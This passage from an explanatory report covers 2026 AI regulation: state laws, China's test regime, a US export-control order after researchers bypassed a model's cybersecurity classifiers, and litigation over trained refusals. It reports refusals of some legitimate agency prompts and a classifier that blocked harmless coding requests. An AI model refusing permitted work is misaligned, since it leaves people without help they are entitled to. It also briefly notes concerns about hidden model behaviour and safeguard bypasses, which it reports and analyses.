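Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, went much further. It required companies to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a company using AI for such decisions could show this care by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework.

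The Act also gave companies a defence against enforcement by the attorney general. To use it, a company had to find and correct the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise comply with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Because the Act referred to the latest version of NIST's framework, NIST could have changed what the defence required without the approval of Colorado's legislature. By contrast, a federal agency that incorporates a standard by reference adopts a specific edition.

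Nobody ever used the defence, because Colorado replaced the Act weeks before it was due to take effect. Governor Jared Polis set up a working group in October 2025 to revise the Act, and the legislature adopted its proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the original Act on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

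Colorado's new AI law focuses on notices, documentation and consumer rights. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme and the defences, so companies there lose their main statutory reason to follow NIST's framework. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may preempt even this narrower version, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

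Texas still has a similar defence. A state law in force since January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. The law mostly bans using AI with harmful intent, such as to encourage people to hurt themselves, so frontier developers will rarely need the defence.

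### California's new rules for auditors

California has tried to regulate the people who check AI systems before deciding what they should check for. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a class of state-designated verifiers, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they will use. The agency looks at their expertise, finances and independence. A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a conflict of interest.

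From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to audit the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must use "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist, and list the standards they apply, such as those of ISO and NIST, according to the text in CalMatters' bill tracker (*AB 1405*, 2026). The agency can remove an auditor from the register for a violation and refer the case to the attorney general.

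Neither law sets the criteria a model must meet to pass. A designated verifier largely proposes its own criteria, though the agency must approve the verifier. An ordinary auditor takes its criteria from industry standards, but the best-known ones contain no limits on dangerous capabilities. That auditor may have to use the developer's own safety framework instead, because AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe whether the company followed its internal safety protocols.

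The legislature had considered stronger versions of SB 813. One from June 2026 would have created a state commission to write standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

| Version of SB 813 | Who would write the yardstick | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A private overseer, in a plan the attorney general could not modify | Certification is a defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
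| June 2026 | A seven-member state commission | Breaking a standard does not by itself create liability |
| Enacted, September 2026 | The verifier proposes its methods; a state agency approves the verifier | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The commission would have published a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for companies that wanted to exceed it. Two of its seven members would have come from AI businesses. The others would have included an academic, a representative of workers and the attorney general.

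### Private overseers in exchange for legal protection

The March 2025 version resembled a proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), published around the same time. Ball wants the government to license several private bodies, which would compete to certify frontier developers. A developer that chose to join and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models.

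Ball argues that an ordinary government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competition would reveal which methods of oversight work. He also wants the overseer to examine the whole company, because developers constantly update their models, so a rule about one model soon goes out of date.

The proposal's main weakness is that a developer could choose the most lenient overseer. Ball includes safeguards against this, but an overseer that depends on developers for its income still has a reason to please them. Legal protection for certified developers makes the problem worse, because people injured after a lenient certification would go without compensation.

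The California Senate Judiciary Committee raised this objection in 2025, pointing out that immunity reduces the incentive to be careful and makes victims absorb losses they did not cause. The committee also noted that Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, though he wrote that the views in the paper were only his own. The bill's defence was broader than the one Ball had proposed because it wasn't limited to misuse by customers.

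SB 813 as enacted keeps the licensed private experts and voluntary participation but drops the legal protection. This change answers the committee's objection but removes the reason to join. A developer that passes an assessment can mention it in court, but a judge or jury may give it little weight. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit, so staying out breaks no law.

Governments could also make private oversight compulsory. In a 2019 paper, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Hadfield again argues for such "regulatory markets" in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). This requirement would make companies join without anyone giving up the right to sue. Companies could still choose a lenient regulator,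 so the government would have to judge the private regulators' results.

Anthropic asked for more than California enacted. In June 2026 it proposed requiring frontier developers by law to hire independent evaluators, who could publish their disagreements with the developers they evaluate. MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI also backed SB 813 and AB 1405, but would prefer Congress to set the requirement. BSA, a software trade group, objected that California was creating an auditing regime before the auditing standards were ready.

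BSA is right that the standards are missing, but the 2028 and 2029 deadlines leave time to develop them. California's laws could then matter more if another law makes audits compulsory, as Illinois's law will from 2028. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", according to MLex. A bipartisan bill in Congress would require audits of frontier developers and override many state rules, but it had not advanced by September.

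### China's registration test

China uses a standard to test AI services before they enter the market. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most general chatbots. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model goes through a simpler local registration. By the end of 2024, the national regulator had approved 302 services.

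The rules themselves are general. The details come from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, which published basic security requirements for generative AI in February 2024. They list 31 risks in five groups, from political content and discrimination to commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. For each risk, the company writes test questions and adds them to question banks, which it must keep up to date. The 2024 text set these minimum tests:

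| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

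The last test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions must cover topics such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the model has to discuss politically sensitive subjects acceptably.

A company can run the assessment itself or hire a third party. It submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, and officials may question the model themselves. If they are not satisfied, the company cannot legally launch the service.

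In November 2025 a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the committee's document and kept its basic design. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so companies are not formally required to follow it. But the regulator uses it to judge applications, which makes it much harder to ignore than ISO/IEC 42001 is in the United States.

Chinese chatbots refuse many political questions. TC260's standard does not fully explain this, because older censorship laws already applied to online services. But the standard does give companies a measurable target that they can train a model to meet.

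The test barely addresses the catastrophic risks covered by California's SB 53. It mostly checks what a model writes, so a model could pass even if it were able to carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. It also doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally. TC260 has published a separate governance framework that discusses weapons and loss of control, but there is no penalty for failing to follow it.

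China's system also differs from the model registry that Hadfield proposes for the United States, which does not have one. Developers would have to disclose a model's size, training data, test results and known risks to the government in confidence, but the model would not have to pass any test. If the government learned of a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and business customers would have to stop using the model. Both systems let officials keep a model off the market. In China, they decide after the company has shown that its model meets a standard, while under Hadfield's proposal they would often act on what they had learned from the disclosures.

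### Who sits on the committees

Company employees do much of the work on standards committees. The work is slow and technical, and members usually cover their own expenses, but a large company can assign staff to it for years. Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, found in early 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part with EU funding, but only national standards bodies vote on the final text.

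These figures show that companies have access, but not whether they get what they want. An employee of a large company may argue for a strict standard that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, or for a weak one that costs little to meet. Companies also disagree with each other. For example, a firm that buys AI systems wants detailed documentation, while its suppliers may want to keep it short.

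In China, companies such as Alibaba and Huawei take part in TC260's work, but the committee operates under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, which also applies the standard. Companies can influence the methods for sampling answers or counting errors, though they have little chance of removing a category of political content that the regulator cares about.

California's SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups will help identify standards and develop the criteria for verifiers. The engineers' employers could later hire those verifiers, and would then have influenced both the criteria and the choice of verifier. The agency can reject the groups' advice, provided it has enough expertise to recognise bad advice.

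Europe's protection against weak standards is the Commission's power to refuse to cite them. That power would be harder to use for frontier models than for recruitment software. Employers, universities and consumer groups can all test a system that ranks job applicants, but few people outside the developers have run a large model without its safeguards.

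## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department in effect took Anthropic's two newest models off the market by telling the company it needed a licence before any foreign national could use them. None of the American laws and standards described so far lets officials do this. The department relied on export controls, which let the government require a licence before technology goes abroad or becomes available to foreign nationals. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

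### From release to shutdown in three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was released to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests about cybersecurity. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

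Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. After the government learned of their report, Dario Amodei and senior officials held several calls. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

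Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence to send either model anywhere in the world or to make it available to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covered Anthropic's own employees unless they were US citizens or permanent residents. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

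Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It could have applied for licences through the department's online portal, but it would have needed approval before serving foreign customers. Breaking the order carried criminal and civil penalties, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

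### The return of the models and what Anthropic promised

On 26 June, after two weeks of intense talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to more than 100 US companies, agencies and other institutions listed in an annex, but Fable stayed offline. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use Mythos, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

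Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He didn't elaborate, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted. He also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

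On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company published four commitments to the government:

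- It will give designated officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share its new safeguards for testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide a significant amount of computing power.
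- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic did not describe these promises as formal conditions for lifting the controls, and some of them continue earlier work. They set no penalties, but the department could respond to a broken promise with another letter, so Anthropic can't drop them as freely as it dropped its pledge to pause. Unlike a binding commitment under the EU's AI Act, these promises are not based on a formal decision that Anthropic could challenge in court.

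### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. A company can normally check these to see whether it needs a licence.

BIS can also tell a company privately that it needs a license, in an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Before the June 2026 order, it had never used one to cut off every foreign national in the world.

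The department kept the Anthropic letter private, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited two legal provisions:

- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, part of the regulations, covers technology that might reach military intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia.

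The order doesn't fit either provision well. Section 744.22 covers a limited set of countries, but the letter also cut off a hospital in Britain. The government could argue that users anywhere might pass their access to a Chinese agency. The letter didn't specify those military intelligence uses.

Section 4817 directs the government to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process, with public notice and comment, before the Commerce Department controls them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping that review may be normal for "is informed" letters, but a challenger could argue that section 4817 requires more.

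The larger question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a customer uses its model. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule works differently depending on what the person receives:

| Situation | What the foreign national receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
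| Anthropic sends a copy of Fable's weights to Paris | The model | Yes |
| A French engineer in San Francisco works directly with the weights | The model | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A French customer in San Francisco asks Fable a question | An answer | Doubtful |
| A French customer in Paris asks Fable a question | An answer | Doubtful |

Customers never see the model's weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it.

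The department's best reply is distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the department still has to explain why this risk matters here when the rule excludes object code, which carries a similar risk of copying. Distillation also doesn't fit the main complaint about Fable, which was that attackers might use the model rather than copy it.

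In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein raises the further possibility that a model's answer is itself an export if it helps someone build a controlled hacking tool, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. That would support restricting dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

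Rozenshtein also notes that in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign customers who use controlled American technology remotely. The House would have had little reason to do this if existing law clearly covered those customers. The order was therefore legally strongest against Anthropic's own foreign engineers and weakest against its ordinary customers. The company couldn't check those customers' nationality, and they were the reason for the global shutdown.

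### Why Anthropic did not sue

The Export Control Reform Act makes export-control orders unusually difficult to challenge. Companies normally sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or poorly explained, but Section 4821 of Title 50 excludes export-control decisions from that kind of review. Anthropic's main complaints were that the government had given it no written evidence and had overreacted to a minor flaw. A court would usually consider such complaints under the Administrative Procedure Act.

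A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers, but the second argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a clothing manufacturer challenged the department's decision to restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to block the decision because the manufacturer had not shown that the department had clearly exceeded its powers. Under that test, Anthropic could not have won merely by showing that the order rested on a novel reading of "export".

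One of Anthropic's customers, the litigation-software start-up Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 Act allows. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the order's legality by early December 2026. The government could now argue that the case is moot because Legion has its access back.

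Anthropic itself does not appear to have challenged the order in court. The limits on review probably influenced that choice but can't fully explain it, since Legion found claims to bring. Anthropic had also already sued the administration twice over its dispute with the Pentagon, as MeriTalk reported. Talks offered a faster way to restore its models, and it got them back within three weeks. A lawsuit might also have damaged relations with the officials whose approval it needed.

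### How strong the security case was

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He described the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix Fable or withdraw it. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

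The government could reasonably worry about even a short delay. If a model helps attackers find serious flaws faster than defenders can repair them, withdrawing it later won't undo the attacks. Semafor also reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their discussions.

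Anthropic answered that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested older and weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but others can check it by testing the models. According to Anthropic, the federal testing centre had also examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler told Congress that this centre handles risk assessment for the department. The centre's reported view makes the order harder to defend, unless officials had intelligence they could not disclose.

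Anthropic also wants an agreed way to rate such bypasses, because companies and governments have no common standard for deciding which ones need urgent action. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale based on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low for what it adds to existing tools. A rating system would not settle who has the final say when the developer and the government disagree about a score.

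The choice of target also raised suspicions of retaliation. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was still fighting Anthropic in court, publicly welcomed the order. CEPA, a think tank, notes that American and British officials had reviewed Fable before its release. None of this proves retaliation, because Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act. But without a published test, outsiders can't tell whether another developer would have received the same letter.

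Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company added that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would halt almost every new release if officials applied the same standard across the industry.

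### Voluntary review and the request to OpenAI

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days early and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that taking part would be voluntary.

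In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed agreements that gave it access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for testing. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Its staff can test models and their safeguards, but the voluntary agreements don't let them stop a release.

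In late June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners because of the model's capabilities. OpenAI released it on those terms on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos. According to Gold, the company objected that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". OpenAI had no known legal duty to agree to the request, but refusing would have been risky because its main competitor had just lost two models overnight.

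At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they didn't follow the executive order's review process. A developer can still legally decline the review.

### Licensing without a licensing law

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the order and the GPT-5.6 request created "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". That description was almost literally true for Anthropic in June, because the company needed a licence and the department decided when that requirement ended.

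The comparison to licensing fits other developers less well. In an ordinary licensing system, nobody may sell the product without approval, but applicants know what they have to prove and can usually appeal. American developers can still release a model without asking anyone, but if officials object, a developer has no published standard to rely on and little chance of an appeal. The government's power is closer to a veto, which it may use against one company and not another.

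The administration defends its approach by pointing to its speed. When the Commerce Department partly reopened access to Mythos on 26 June, its spokesman stressed how quickly officials had acted, and Kessler told Congress in July that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. A full licensing process might well have taken longer to deal with Fable, but the need for speed justifies a temporary emergency order better than it justifies leaving the rules undefined afterwards.

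An article in War on the Rocks proposes a statutory agency that could act under strict limits. The government would have to prove its case with an independently validated finding, and courts could review its orders, which would lapse if it missed deadlines. These limits would address most of Anthropic's complaints about the June order. ARI also wants a clear procedure for blocking dangerous models, but it would require developers to pass government-set safety tests before release as well, and an independent body would check that they met the standards.

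House members with similar concerns wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that he appeared to be using export controls in a significant new way (*Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, also complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases but gave no date.

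The Democrats' victories in the November elections make closer scrutiny likely. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to question the Commerce Department about its export decisions and the testing centre about its independence. The firm also advises companies to be careful about voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law on blocking frontier models, and no second such order appears to have become public.

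## Anthropic's limits on military use, in two federal courts

Anthropic tried to use its contracts with the US military to limit what the government could do with Claude. The contracts barred the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. In early 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, insisted that Anthropic drop both limits. When the company refused, the department declared it a risk to national security. Anthropic challenged the decision in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

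### Contract terms and trained refusals

A developer's contract can include a usage policy, and a customer that breaks the policy may lose access or face a lawsuit. Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy on its own, but it needs the customer's agreement to change a signed contract.

A developer can also train the model to decline certain requests, whatever the customer's contract says. Anthropic's commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes block it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used this version, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then had to work with the government and its partners to make the model usable for disease research.

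The military mostly used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always contained the two limits. These facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Anthropic could not enforce those limits technically. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the scoring software could not block anything. The company also could not see directly how the department used the model, so it relied on the department to comply and would have had to learn of a breach from someone else.

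Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without human control, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not rule out all such monitoring.

### From the demand to the ban

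The department had worked under these terms since 2024 without treating them as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" by the military and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026, War Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

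The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who should decide. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He considered this an "approval role" in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

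Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second as essential to national security.

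Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next events came quickly:

- **27 February, 3:47pm:** President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments like War to phase it out.
- **About an hour later:** Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic.
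- **2 March:** Michael completed a four-page memo on the risks.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two separate statutes.
- **4 March:** Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.
- **5 March:** The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

Agencies acted on Trump's post before Hegseth had signed any formal decision. On the day of the post, the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude and the government's central purchasing agency suspended Anthropic's models.

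Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two statutes set different routes for judicial review. One case went to Lin, a trial judge in California. The other went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as the second statute requires.

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

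### "Adversary" and "any person"

The two statutes define a supply chain risk in slightly different words. Lin's case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The D.C. Circuit's case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 Act. It covers the risk that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise ..." a product.

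| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
| Was a hearing necessary first? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

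Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage. Congress passed it out of fear that suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. Anthropic had openly stated which terms it would not accept and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin wrote that a vendor doesn't become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on contract terms.

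The department argued that Anthropic's hostility during the negotiations made sabotage more likely. Michael's memo had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it. The model doesn't change on its own, and updating it means replacing it entirely with a new version that the department and its cloud providers have already tested.

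The department then stopped relying on that danger and argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. This is a more serious concern, because nobody can fully inspect how a large model works, and tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But it applies to every AI supplier, as the government conceded. The department had no evidence that Anthropic was more likely than its rivals to tamper with a model, and was suspicious mainly because Anthropic had argued with it in public.

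Lin also found serious procedural faults. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth repeated the statute's wording but never discussed an alternative. The department's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Lin concluded that the department assembled its reasons after Hegseth had announced the result.

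Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read section 4713 much more broadly. According to the National Law Review, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. They reasoned that the statute covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's motive. They accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive under section 3252, where the words "adversary" and "subvert" more clearly suggest such a motive.

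Under the majority's reading, the difference between a contract term and a trained refusal matters legally. Training changes the software, while a contract term does not and so would be hard to call manipulation of a product. Lin's finding that the two limits in Claude Gov's usage policy were purely contractual does not contradict the majority, because Anthropic also trained its models to follow certain values. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could also cover Anthropic's competitors.

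Suppose one company secretly adds code to a drone to disable its guidance system. Another sells translation software that won't process calls between Americans, and says so in its contract. Section 3252 covers only the first company, and only if it is an adversary. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, the department could exclude both.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

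Henderson's dissent relies on the common interpretive rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. A park rule against "fires, fireworks or other hazards" would not normally ban bicycles, though a bicycle can be hazardous. "Otherwise manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she would limit it to intentionally subversive or deceptive acts.

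She also argued that the majority's reading left Congress little reason to mention sabotage or malice, since any deliberate change to a product's function would count as manipulation. Under that reading, a government that dislikes a contractor's restrictions could designate the contractor a security risk for enforcing them, even if the restrictions were lawful and the contractor acted in good faith.

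The majority's reading might extend to ordinary commercial software. The National Law Review suggests that a subscription provider could be a risk because it can cut off a customer that does not pay, and an app developer because it can send updates. Under Henderson's reading, neither would be a risk without evidence of subversion or deception.

The majority can answer that Congress already had section 3252 as a model when it wrote the 2018 Act, and replaced "adversary" with "any person". Congress also added "extract data" to the list, and extracting data need not be malicious, since many companies collect data for ordinary business reasons. An honest supplier's refusal can also disrupt an operation as badly as a saboteur's code.

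Section 4713 also requires that the risk be significant, the exclusion necessary, and no less intrusive measure reasonably available. These limits could protect ordinary suppliers from a broad definition of risk, but the majority applied them leniently. It accepted that the department could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. Henderson's narrower definition would give suppliers stronger protection, and her argument from the list seems to fit the statute's wording better than the majority's.

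### Was it punishment for speech?

Both courts had to decide why the department acted. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for speaking on matters of public concern, but it doesn't require the government to accept the company's contract terms.

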